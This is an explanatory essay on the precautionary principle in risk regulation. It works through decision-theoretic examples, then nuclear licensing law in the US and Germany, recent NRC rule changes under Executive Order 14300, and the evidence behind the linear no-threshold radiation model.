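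A two-period version of the example shows how large this value can be. The technology brings 5 in each period if it is harmless. If it is harmful, any use causes the loss of 1,000, even if it is later withdrawn. A study during the first period will show for certain whether it is harmful. The regulator can permit it now, ban it permanently, or wait for the study and permit it only if it proves harmless. Waiting gives up the first 5 but avoids the loss, so its expected value is 5 × (1 − *p*).

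| Chance of harm | Permit now | Wait for the study | Ban permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7.98 | 4.99 | 0 |
| 0.8% | 1.92 | 4.96 | 0 |
| 5% | −40.50 | 4.75 | 0 |

Permitting the technology immediately is now best only if the chance of harm is below about 0.5 per cent, down from about 1 per cent. At 0.8 per cent, permitting it immediately is still better than a permanent ban, but waiting is better than both. Waiting is also better than a permanent ban unless harm is certain, so the regulator can rule out a permanent ban without knowing *p*.

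These results depend on the study's accuracy. If it detected only half of all harmful technologies and never raised a false alarm, waiting would give up half the benefit to avoid half the expected harm. The threshold would return to about 1 per cent, and waiting would have no advantage. Delay is therefore a sensible precaution only if someone uses it to learn something useful.

Inaction can have irreversible effects too. Chisholm and Clarke point to greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that waits for better climate science adds to a stock it cannot easily remove. In that case, the value of keeping options open favors acting early.

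In 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich extended this reasoning to harms that build up gradually. They asked whether a society that expects to learn more should reduce its emissions now, and found that the answer depends on its attitude to risk. Expecting to learn more is a reason to keep options open, but it also makes the future less worrying, because people will be able to adjust once they know more. In their model, this expectation is certain to justify reducing emissions now only if the society's prudence, which economists define as the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is at least twice as strong as its aversion to risk.

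In the formula economists most often use for people's preferences, this condition holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 or less, and many estimates are higher. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) likewise concludes that only a restricted class of preferences always favours early caution. The prospect of knowing more later is therefore a strong argument against an all-or-nothing irreversible step, as in the example, but a much weaker one for cutting a gradual emission.

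### Is the principle incoherent?

The Swedish philosopher Martin Peterson made a more radical objection than Sunstein's. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he proved two theorems which, he argued, show that no version of the principle can be a reasonable rule for decisions that might have fatal outcomes. He listed conditions that any rational decision rule should meet, then showed that a precautionary rule cannot meet them all.

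The central conflict is between a precautionary rule and the condition that trade-offs must be possible. The rule is that if two options could end in equally terrible disasters, the regulator should choose the one less likely to do so. The condition is that if an option loses some of its ordinary benefits, some reduction in its chance of disaster will exactly make up for the loss. Suppose one design of a technology is worth 10 and has a 2 per cent chance of disaster, while a safer design is worth only 1. On expected value, the two are equally good when the safer design's chance of disaster is about 1.1 per cent. But the rule requires the regulator to choose the safer design whenever its chance is below 2 per cent, even at 1.999 per cent. No reduction can leave the regulator indifferent between the two, so the rule violates the condition.

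The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem disputed the conclusion in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that Boyer-Kassem did not question the theorem's logic. Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Their disagreement must therefore be about the theorem's premises. A defender of precaution can deny that every loss of benefit should be treated as equal to some exact amount of catastrophic risk. But such a defender must then give up a benefit of 9 to reduce the chance of disaster from 2 to 1.999 per cent, which lowers the expected harm by only 0.01. Randall replies that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes and a judgement about which is more likely, and regulators who need the principle usually lack both.

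The argument damages any rule that gives absolute priority to the slightest reduction in the chance of disaster. It does less damage to versions that ignore small differences in probability, such as the one the American philosopher Daniel Steel developed in a 2014 book. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that for Steel there is no single precautionary rule. A regulator constructs one for each context by specifying what harm counts, how much evidence of it is necessary, and which precaution to take. Two requirements, which Steel groups as proportionality, limit these choices. Consistency means that the resulting rule must not also forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that the regulator should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

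Steel's procedure starts from a safety target, which in the example might be to avoid any loss of 1,000 or more. The regulator first tries a lenient standard of evidence, such as a scientifically plausible way for the loss to occur. The technology meets this standard, so the rule recommends a ban. The regulator must then check whether the ban could plausibly cause a loss of 1,000 as well, perhaps by prolonging the use of a dangerous substitute. If it could, the rule also recommends against the ban and so fails the test of consistency. The regulator can then look for another precaution or demand stronger evidence, which may exist for only one of the two dangers. If the ban passes but a containment system costing 3 would also meet the target, containment is more efficient, because a ban gives up the full 10.

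This procedure answers Sunstein well, because it makes the regulator look for the harms a precaution might cause before adopting it. It also encourages intermediate measures. The OECD notes that the charge of paralysis applies especially when officials use the principle high up in government, where it tends to produce yes-or-no decisions. But applying the same standard to both sides doesn't guarantee an answer. If the evidence that the ban would be catastrophic and the evidence against the technology are equally strong, raising the standard of evidence excludes both dangers from consideration or neither. The result can also depend heavily on the safety target. If the target is to avoid losses of 1,000, a ban that might cause losses of 990 passes the test.

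Steel's reply to Peterson is less complete. Steel lets costs influence the choice only among precautions that already meet the target, so even a very large benefit cannot justify an exception. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* includes both Gardiner's and Steel's versions among those that can require caution even where standard cost-benefit analysis would not. Supporters of these versions regard this as the purpose of the principle, but anyone who accepts Peterson's condition on trade-offs will regard it as a mistake.

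### False alarms and missed alarms

Both sides of this debate accept that a regulator can mistakenly restrict something harmless (a false alarm) or permit something harmful (a missed alarm). In the example, a false alarm causes a loss of 10 and a missed alarm causes a loss of 1,000.

Industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013, under which EU institutions should fully assess how any rule they propose would affect innovation. Opponents see it as a lobbying device to neutralise precaution. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Under the weak precautionary principle, regulators should count all the losses from missed alarms, and they can do this in the same calculation as counting all the losses from false alarms, as the weak innovation principle requires.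 The strong forms conflict because their supporters treat one kind of loss as if it were infinite, so no finite loss on the other side can outweigh it.

Kaivanto's model comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how people and machines pick out a signal from noise. The regulator has a piece of evidence, such as the result of a toxicity test, and must decide how alarming it has to be before stepping in. The answer is a critical likelihood ratio, which says how many times more probable the result must be if the technology is harmful than if it is harmless:

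critical ratio = (chance harmless ÷ chance harmful) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed alarm)

If the prior chance of harm is 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 999 × 10/1,000, or about 10, so the regulator should step in only if the test result is at least ten times as probable from a harmful technology as from a harmless one. At 1 per cent the ratio is about 1. At 10 per cent it is 0.09, so the regulator should step in unless the result is at least eleven times as probable from a harmless technology as from a harmful one. Scientists, however, often use a fixed standard of proof that ignores the consequences of a mistake, and Kaivanto sees the precautionary principle as a patch for that mismatch.

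When the ratio is extremely low, hardly any test result could reassure the regulator enough to forgo a restriction, so there is no reason to wait for the test to finish before imposing one. Kaivanto calls this a red light. When the ratio is extremely high, hardly any result could justify a restriction, and the light is green. In between, the light is amber, and the regulator should wait and monitor. The width of the amber zone depends on how well the test distinguishes harmful technologies from harmless ones. If the test is useless, there is no amber zone, and the decision depends on whether the chance of harm is above or below about 1 per cent.

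Suppose instead that the test is weak but informative, with harmful technologies scoring on average one standard deviation higher than harmless ones. With Kaivanto's illustrative tolerance, the amber zone in the example then runs from about a 0.04 per cent chance of harm to about 19 per cent. A regulator who cannot tell 0.1 per cent from 5 per cent does not need to, because both call for waiting for the test. This assumes, as the two-period example did, that no irreversible harm occurs in the meantime.

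A regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product on a limited scale under supervision, can limit the possible harm while the regulator learns. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit specific uses of AI but not general-purpose models, which have so many possible uses, including malicious ones, that nobody can credibly list the costs of wrongly permitting or restricting them. Even for simpler technologies, Kaivanto expects interest groups to contest every number in the calculation. For example, a company that values its product at 100 instead of 10 raises the acceptable chance of harm from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, without any new evidence that the product is safe.

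## Who must prove that a reactor is safe

An electricity company, its neighbours and a minister may estimate the chance of a reactor accident differently, and calculation cannot settle the disagreement. Legislators dealt with this by deciding in advance who must produce the evidence. A company must satisfy the regulator that its reactor is safe enough before running it, and nobody has to show that the reactor is dangerous to keep it switched off. How demanding this is in practice depends on the legal standard, who examines the evidence, and how much money the company has already spent when it has to supply the proof.

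### From application to operating licence

The traditional American procedure has two stages. The company first asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit and submits a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the site, the design and the accidents the plant should withstand. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, then examine it in detail, usually sending the company long lists of questions. They also assess the environmental effects. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, gives a separate opinion. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a hearing before the NRC issues the permit, even if nobody opposes the plant.

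While the company builds, inspectors visit the site. The company then submits a final safety analysis of the plant as built, with its plans for operation and emergencies. People the plant could affect may ask for another hearing, but they get one only if they raise a specific objection and give some support for it. Before it grants an operating licence, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a single licence to build and operate a plant. They must still show, before loading fuel, that the finished plant passes the tests and inspections listed in the licence.

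West German authorities divided the licensing process into even smaller steps. As Danzmann described the procedure in the 1970s, the authority had to announce a project in its official gazette and a local newspaper once the application documents were complete, and a public hearing followed. The authority then licensed the plant in parts. The Isar 1 reactor in Bavaria received nine partial licences and 15 modification licences. In Britain, the operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to borrow this format.

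If the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator can ask for more evidence, attach conditions such as a limit on power, or refuse. In January 2022 the NRC refused an application from Oklo, a Californian company that wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho. Oklo had left gaps in its account of possible accidents and of which components mattered for safety, so the staff could not finish their review. The NRC did not find the design unsafe, and Oklo was free to apply again. Japan's regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart in 2024 on similar grounds, because the operator could not rule out an active fault under it.

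A company has to prove less about safety to build a reactor than to operate it, and this can weaken the later requirement. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, permitted construction of Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor near Detroit designed to produce more fuel than it used. The commission's own safety advisers had written that they lacked the information to call it safe at that site. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the law required the full safety finding only before operation. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that by then the company would have invested so much that the commission would find it hard to refuse a licence. The commission did license Fermi 1, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted, though nobody was hurt.

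A German case supports Douglas's argument. Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, describes how courts annulled several licences for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant on the Rhine, partly because the authorities had disregarded the risk from earthquakes. The operator, which had already built and started the plant, threatened to claim compensation from the state government for issuing unlawful licences. In a settlement, the operator gave up the plant and its claim in return for permission to produce the lost electricity at its other reactors, which therefore ran for longer. Winter, who has acted as counsel in nuclear litigation, calls this a Pyrrhic victory for the plaintiffs.

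### Germany: the precaution that science requires

Section 7 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act allows a licence only if the applicant has guarded against damage with "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The leading interpretation is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The case began after the authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in December 1972, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it asked the Constitutional Court whether the Act was too vague.

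The judges upheld the Act and defended its vagueness. They compared three ways of tying a law to technology. A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules. Officials then need only find out what most practitioners think, but the law lags behind new developments. A law can instead refer to the state of the art, which also covers methods that practitioners have not yet generally accepted. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by referring to scientific knowledge. If scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence. The judges thought that fixed statutory limits would soon be out of date and would protect people less well than a standard that rises with knowledge.

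The applicant does not have to prove that an accident is impossible. The court held that the Act permits no residual damage, but that the authority may license a plant even if it cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still if the possible harm is graver. The risk that remains after the best possible precautions is called the residual risk. Since human knowledge always leaves some uncertainty, the judges set the limit at what they called practical reason. Citizens must accept the uncertainty beyond that limit as a burden of living in society, provided the state has met its obligations. The legal scholar Robert Rybski finds that the court has applied this idea consistently since then, despite controversy.

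The sliding scale resembles the expected-value threshold in the previous section, where a loss ten times as large lowers the acceptable probability about tenfold. But the court gave no figures, and its rule does not take into account the benefits of a particular reactor. Parliament had already weighed the benefits when it decided to allow nuclear power. The judges added that parliament might have to reconsider that decision if unforeseen developments called it into question.

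The Kalkar decision left open how to treat a danger that scientists merely suspect. The Federal Administrative Court addressed this question in December 1985, in a case about a plant planned at Wyhl on the upper Rhine. It held that the authority must consider established dangers and also damage that it cannot exclude because scientists can neither confirm nor deny the causal link. The authority may not rely on the majority opinion alone. It must take every tenable scientific view into account and make cautious assumptions to allow for the remaining uncertainty. COMEST described a similar duty to act twenty years later, but the German duty was legally binding and a named authority had to carry it out.

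The same judgment limited courts' power to overrule the authority. A lower court in Freiburg had ruled that the steel vessel around the Wyhl reactor needed a concrete mantle in case it burst. According to Winter, the higher courts overturned this requirement as exaggerated. In a letter from a later lawsuit, published by the anti-nuclear doctors' organisation IPPNW, a court wrote that it understood Wyhl to mean that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own. Neighbours could therefore appeal to a demanding standard, but the authority decided what that standard required in each case.

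The authority must keep reviewing safety after it makes a decision. Lierman, in *The legal application of the precautionary and ALARA principles*, describes a 1996 ruling on the Krümmel plant near Hamburg. The Federal Administrative Court said that officials must raise their standards if new findings show that the old ones are insufficient.

In 2010 the Constitutional Court dealt with a complaint that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, quotes the court as saying that current knowledge must "completely" rule out a disaster of apocalyptic size. The complaint still failed, because the judges held that a complainant must offer at least a conceivable scientific link between the experiment and the harm, however large the alleged harm. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.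 This plausibility test answers part of the worry that a large enough imagined catastrophe could justify stopping anything.

The other case concerned a deliberate aircraft crash. In 2012 the Federal Administrative Court had ruled that a terrorist crash into a store for spent fuel was not a residual risk, so the authority had to require protection against it. In its *Judgment of 21 January 2021*, the court allowed such a crash to be classed as a residual risk for new storage areas at Isar 1, a reactor then being dismantled, because these areas would hold only low- and medium-level waste. A crash there could do far less damage, and the areas would have little symbolic value as a target.

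Neither Kalkar nor Wyhl ever produced electricity. At Wyhl, the state government refused further licences because of continuing protest. At Kalkar, the operator finished the reactor under licences that had survived every lawsuit, but the state government had turned against plutonium technology and refused permission to run it. Political precaution stopped both plants after the companies had met the legal burden of proof as the courts understood it.

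### The United States: adequate protection

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act requires a plant to provide "adequate protection" to the health and safety of the public. American law has no equivalent of the German reference to science, and Congress left the NRC to define adequate protection. In practice the NRC presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the agency's regulations, although the agency can demand more. The applicant must give reasonable assurance that the plant is adequately safe, but does not have to prove it beyond doubt.

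"Reasonable assurance" has no fixed numerical value. When the owner of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey applied to run it for another twenty years, opponents wanted the owner to show with 95 per cent confidence that a corroded steel containment shell was still thick enough. The commissioners replied in 2009 that reasonable assurance does not correspond to 95 per cent or any other percentage. It depends on technical judgement of the case and on compliance with the regulations. The regulator can therefore accept different kinds of evidence for different problems, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the standard has become weaker.

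Nuclear regulation differs more clearly from ordinary regulation in how it treats cost. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. This rule resembles a strong version of the precautionary principle, since an operator that cannot afford adequate protection cannot run its plant. The NRC may also ask for safety beyond that level, but there it can weigh the expense, which resembles cost-benefit analysis. German law has no such threshold, and the duty of precaution continues until only the residual risk is left. That duty grows as scientists learn more.

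Courts in the United States and Germany are both reluctant to overrule a regulator on science. In 1983 the US Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when the NRC makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and the German court took much the same position in the Wyhl case two years later. Under both standards, a few officials and their expert advisers usually make the most important judgement.

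### When the people at risk live in another country

A licensing system protects people inside a country's borders by making the applicant convince a national regulator. It gives foreigners no comparable protection. Ireland tried to obtain it in 2001, when Britain authorised a new plant at Sellafield, on the English shore of the Irish Sea, to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland began arbitration under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea and asked for an interim order to stop the plant from starting up on about 20 December. The arbitrators would not have taken office by then, so the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had to decide the request, in *The MOX Plant Case* (2001).

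Ireland argued that once plutonium entered the plant, some radioactive discharge into the sea would follow and nobody could undo it. It said that starting the plant was itself nearly irreversible, because cutting off the plutonium later would not restore the plant to its earlier state. It also warned of accidents and, two months after the 11 September attacks, of terrorism. Ireland considered Britain's last published environmental assessment of the plant, from 1993, inadequate and out of date. In Ireland's view, the precautionary principle obliged Britain to show that no harm would arise.

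Britain answered that its evidence showed the risk of pollution, if any, to be "infinitesimally small". It argued that Ireland had supplied no proof of serious harm and that the precautionary principle did not apply on these facts. Britain denied that the start-up was irreversible, but conceded that decommissioning the plant would be technically and financially difficult if Ireland won.

On 3 December the tribunal unanimously declined to stop the plant. It saw no urgent need for an order in the short time before the arbitrators could take over, and it recorded Britain's assurances that the plant would cause no additional shipments of radioactive material by sea and export no fuel before October 2002. But it imposed a measure that Ireland had not requested. It held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to cooperate, and ordered them to consult at once, exchange information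 about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks, and devise measures against pollution where appropriate. Each had to report by 17 December, three days before the plant was due to start.

The tribunal did not say whether the precautionary principle applied or which side had the burden of proof. Ireland gained a right to information, which matters to people who bear a risk they did not choose, but the plant went ahead. No court settled the main question. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland should have brought the dispute under European law, and Ireland withdrew the case the next year. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said, in a dispute over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach may help in interpreting a treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof. In disputes between states, the complaining country usually still has to produce the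 evidence.

That is a serious disadvantage if the other country holds the data. Yin's *Challenges behind the Implementation of the Precautionary Principle* reports that Britain later told the arbitrators that doses from THORP, the neighbouring reprocessing plant, were a fraction of 1 per cent of natural background radiation. Ireland replied that the operator's calculation method understated the radioactivity it discharged. Britain could treat the risk as measured and therefore as a matter for prevention, but Ireland considered the measurement itself uncertain. Yin sees a conflict of interest behind such disputes, because the country that builds a plant gets the electricity and jobs while its neighbours share the danger.

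Treaties do little to correct this. Nuclear treaties seldom state the precautionary principle, and none of the nine official or influential wordings that Yin and Zou (2021) list, from the 1987 North Sea declaration to COMEST's definition, comes from a nuclear safety treaty. The closest is a passage on radioactive waste in Agenda 21, the non-binding action plan that governments adopted at Rio in 1992. It asks states not to store or dispose of such waste near the sea unless scientific evidence shows that this poses no unacceptable risk, and to make appropriate use of the precautionary approach. Yin and Zou conclude that governments and courts have not effectively put the principle into practice in making, enforcing or applying nuclear safety law.

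The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) never mentions the precautionary principle, but it requires a precautionary procedure: every member country must have a licensing system and forbid anyone to run a nuclear power station without a licence. Weak enforcement is a larger problem than the missing wording. Governments review one another's safety reports, but no international body can refuse a licence on behalf of neighbouring countries. Yin adds that the commission overseeing the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards expects each country to pay its own member's expenses, so poorer countries may have little say in the standards.

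### Faster licensing under Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which reforms the NRC on the premise that it has been too cautious, trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and calls for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, including its assumptions about low doses of radiation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that has long criticised the NRC as too lenient, warned that the order would weaken independent oversight.

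The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made its licensing changes in stages. Its rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), which took effect in May, changed the hearing that must precede a construction permit. Since 1972 the official in charge had to make specific findings on the plant's environmental effects. The NRC dropped this requirement because the Atomic Energy Act mandates a hearing but no particular findings. The NRC can now hold the hearing earlier, so that it does not delay the licence. The NRC says the rule neither adds nor relaxes safety requirements.

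Under an October 2026 rule, companies that have tested a reactor in an Energy Department or Defense Department programme may reuse the test data and analysis when they apply for a commercial licence. The NRC expects this to shorten its reviews and let it handle more of them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, described the existing route as slow and expensive.

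The opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York. Critics objected that some of the data might be classified, and that the two departments use different risk thresholds and containment rules from those for commercial plants. A company could then satisfy the NRC with evidence gathered to meet another standard. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements and that it will review every application independently. It also added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards stay the same. Reusing good test data is sensible, because a pump performs the same whether the army or a company paid for the test. The objection about secrecy is harder to answer, because independent experts cannot find errors in documents they are not allowed to read.

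New rules for contested hearings, published on 3 November 2026, change what people must do to challenge an application. A law firm writing in the National Law Review calls them the most significant changes to the NRC's procedure since 2004. The rules sort cases into three tracks by complexity. The NRC expects hearings on the fastest track to finish in under six months and those on the two slower tracks within about 11 to 13.5 months. Challengers must now name the legal requirement they think the applicant has breached, and say whether the application deals with the matter inadequately or omits it. After a set date, anyone who raises a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.

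The NRC aims to settle disputes within the order's deadlines, and it dropped two proposals that would have been harder on challengers. One would have restricted representation by non-lawyers, and the other would have made both sides argue the substance of an objection before the judges had agreed to hear it. The basic test for admitting an objection is unchanged, and the applicant still bears the burden of proof once a hearing begins. But a residents' group may need months to find an engineer who can read a safety analysis, and the new timetable makes a late objection less likely to be heard, even if it is sound.

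On 17 November the NRC also issued a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Congress gave the committee legal status in 1957, after the dispute over its advice on Fermi 1. According to The Vanguard USA, the committee will concentrate on safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". It will no longer automatically review applications to extend a plant's licence or examine the NRC's safety research every three years. It also loses the right to propose a new regulation and get an answer from the commissioners within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

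The NRC argues that the change directs scarce expertise to where it is needed, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has said that the rule reflects the committee's mission. The committee will still examine new designs, including any as unfamiliar as Fermi 1 was in 1956, and the NRC can ask it for other studies. But the savings are small, at less than $400,000 a year, and the committee loses much of its power to raise problems that the commissioners have not asked about. When an old plant seeks an extension, there will usually be one fewer independent check on the applicant's evidence.

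The applicant still bears the burden of proof under these rules, but they reduce the time and the number of people available to test its submissions, while the NRC is losing staff. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the most senior and experienced people were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The order allows the NRC to pause the 18-month review period only if the applicant is at fault. If the evidence on a new reactor is still inconclusive when that period ends, the NRC can refuse the licence, as it did with Oklo, or decide that the gaps in the evidence are unimportant, and tired or inexperienced reviewers are more likely to miss serious gaps.

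## Low doses of radiation: assuming harm and reducing exposure

A reactor that never has an accident still exposes people to radiation. Workers receive small doses when they repair pumps or replace fuel, and neighbours receive far smaller ones from the gases and liquids that a plant releases in normal operation. Nobody has shown directly whether doses this small cause cancer. Most regulators assume that they do, and require operators to reduce doses even when they are already within the legal limits. The US NRC now proposes to drop that requirement while keeping the assumption.

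### Why small doses are hard to study

A large dose of radiation kills so many cells that it burns the skin or causes radiation sickness. These injuries occur only above a threshold dose, so a regulator can set a limit safely below it. Cancer can start from damage to the DNA of a single cell, and a larger dose makes the disease more likely without making it more severe. Scientists disagree about whether there is a dose too small to cause cancer.

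About 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point and about 20 per cent die of it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Doctors usually cannot tell a tumour caused by radiation from any other, so researchers have to compare death rates between groups who received different doses.

Detecting harm from small doses requires studying very large groups of people. Suppose that 1,000 millisieverts adds five percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionally less. Among *N* people with the usual 20 per cent risk, the number of cancer deaths varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 × √*N*. Researchers would want the number of extra deaths to be at least twice this standard deviation before taking it seriously.

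| Dose per person | People needed | Cancer deaths expected anyway | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 millisieverts | 25,600 | 5,120 | 128 |
| 10 millisieverts | 2.56 million | 512,000 | 1,280 |
| 1 millisievert | 256 million | 51.2 million | 12,800 |

Each tenfold reduction in dose requires a group a hundred times larger, and at 1 millisievert the study would need about three-quarters of the population of the United States. Even these group sizes are underestimates, because they assume researchers know exactly how many people would have died of cancer anyway. At 10 millisieverts the extra risk is only 0.05 percentage points, and a slight difference in smoking between two groups could produce or hide an effect of that size.

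### The linear no-threshold model

Regulators fill this gap with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which extends a straight line from the doses at which researchers can measure an effect down to zero:

added risk of fatal cancer = 5 per cent per sievert × dose in sieverts

One millisievert therefore adds 0.005 percentage points, or 5 in 100,000, to a person's risk, raising a risk of 20 per cent to 20.005 per cent. A CT scan of 10 millisieverts adds 5 in 10,000, and seventy years of natural radiation at 2.5 millisieverts a year add almost 1 percentage point.

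The 5 per cent is an average for a whole population, and the risk is higher for children. The figure also includes a correction by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists whose advice most governments follow, which judged that a given amount of radiation does about half as much harm at low doses as the high-dose data suggest.

A physical argument supports the straight line. At a dose of about 1 millisievert of gamma radiation, roughly one electron track crosses the nucleus of each cell. A smaller dose hits fewer cells but does just as much damage to each cell it hits. If every damaged cell has the same small chance of starting a cancer, the risk must fall in proportion to the dose. The weak point is the assumption that cells respond to damage in the same way at every dose. Cells can repair DNA and destroy damaged neighbours, and these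 defences may work better when there is less damage.

According to its 2026 proposal, the NRC adopted LNT for its current standards in 1991 as a matter of policy, because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. The commissioners admitted then that nobody had firmly established whether cancers occur at very low doses. The choice fits COMEST's definition of precaution, since the harm is plausible and its probability unknown, and French authorities also classify the model as precautionary. The model also places the burden of proof on anyone who says that low doses are safe.

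The model is simple, which makes it easy to misuse. If a million people each receive 1 millisievert, the formula gives 50 deaths. With a big enough population, it gives a large death toll even when each person's dose is tiny. An air passenger receives about 0.01 millisieverts in two or three hours, so if everyone on Earth took one such flight, the formula would give some 4,000 deaths. In 2007 the ICRP advised against calculating deaths this way from trivial individual doses, and in 2012 the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation gave similar advice for doses at or below the natural background.

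If LNT is true, though, those people would die whether or not anyone calculated the number. The advice against calculating it makes sense because nobody knows whether the formula is accurate at such low doses. Of the same million people, 200,000 will die of cancer anyway. The radiation could cause no additional deaths, or perhaps 100, so a newspaper that reports "50 deaths" is presenting a cautious assumption as a forecast.

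### What the studies have found

The most important evidence comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 1950 the Life Span Study has followed about 120,000 people, including some 27,000 who were away from both cities when the bombs fell. Researchers asked survivors where they had been and what had shielded them, then calculated each person's dose. Most were far enough away to receive less than 100 millisieverts.

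Ozasa and colleagues (2012) analysed deaths up to 2003 among 86,611 survivors with estimated doses. Of these, 10,929 had died of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood), and the researchers attributed about 527 of these deaths to radiation. For someone aged 30 at the time of the bombing, a dose of one gray raised the death rate from solid cancer at age 70 by about 42 per cent. (The gray measures absorbed energy, and for gamma rays one gray equals one sievert.) The best estimate of the threshold was zero, but the data were also compatible with a threshold as high as 0.15 gray, or 150 millisieverts.

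These results strongly support a link at high doses but are less conclusive below about 100 millisieverts. The survivors also received most of their dose in an instant, whereas a nuclear worker might take decades to accumulate the same amount, which would give cells time to repair the damage between exposures. Risk also may not rise in a straight line with dose for everybody. Grant and colleagues (2017), who studied new cancer cases among the same survivors, found that risk curved upward with dose among men, so a straight line through the high-dose data would overstate their risk at low doses.

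The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) addresses the objection that the bomb survivors received their doses all at once. Richardson and colleagues (2023) combined records for 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, most of whom wore badges that measured their exposure over many years. By the end of the study, 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 27 to 77 per cent. This is close to the figure for the bomb survivors, although the workers received their doses slowly.

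When the researchers looked only at cumulative doses below 100 milligrays, the estimated effect per gray roughly doubled but became less precise. They had no smoking histories for most workers, so as an indirect check they excluded lung cancer, the cancer most closely tied to smoking, and the result changed only modestly. On the main estimate, a worker who accumulates 10 milligrays has a cancer death rate about half a per cent higher than a similar worker with no occupational dose. That effect is small enough that biases smaller than any from smoking could still account for part of it.

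Supporters of a threshold argue that regulators should not act on effects that nobody can reliably find. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes a report by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, who reviewed the literature. They concluded that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 100 millisieverts received slowly. They pointed to cells' repair mechanisms and proposed scrapping LNT as the basis for regulation. They would keep the annual limit for workers at 50 millisieverts and raise the limit for the public from 1 to 5.

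Evidence from the coastal district of Karunagappally in Kerala, India, offers some support for this view. The sand there contains radioactive thorium, which gives some residents several times the usual background dose. Nair and colleagues (2009) followed 69,958 residents for an average of ten and a half years and found no increase in cancer with dose. But their confidence interval included increases of up to 46 per cent per gray, about the same as among the bomb survivors, so the study could not distinguish between no effect and the effect LNT predicts.

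Much of the case for a threshold relies on studies of small doses that found no statistically significant effect. Most such studies would fail to find one even if LNT is correct, because they are too small. The NRC cites *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), an analysis of research on people who received low doses, which concludes that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts. NRC staff had argued earlier that a threshold would require DNA repair to work perfectly at low doses, or a single particle track to be incapable of starting a cancer.

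A more radical theory, hormesis, is that low doses are good for people because they stimulate the body's defences. In 2004 Taiwanese researchers reported that people living in apartments built with radioactive steel had a cancer death rate only 3 per cent of the general population's. But the residents were younger than average, and the comparison did not properly account for this. Hwang and colleagues (2006) allowed for age and found about a fifth fewer cancers than expected overall, but more leukaemia than expected among the men.

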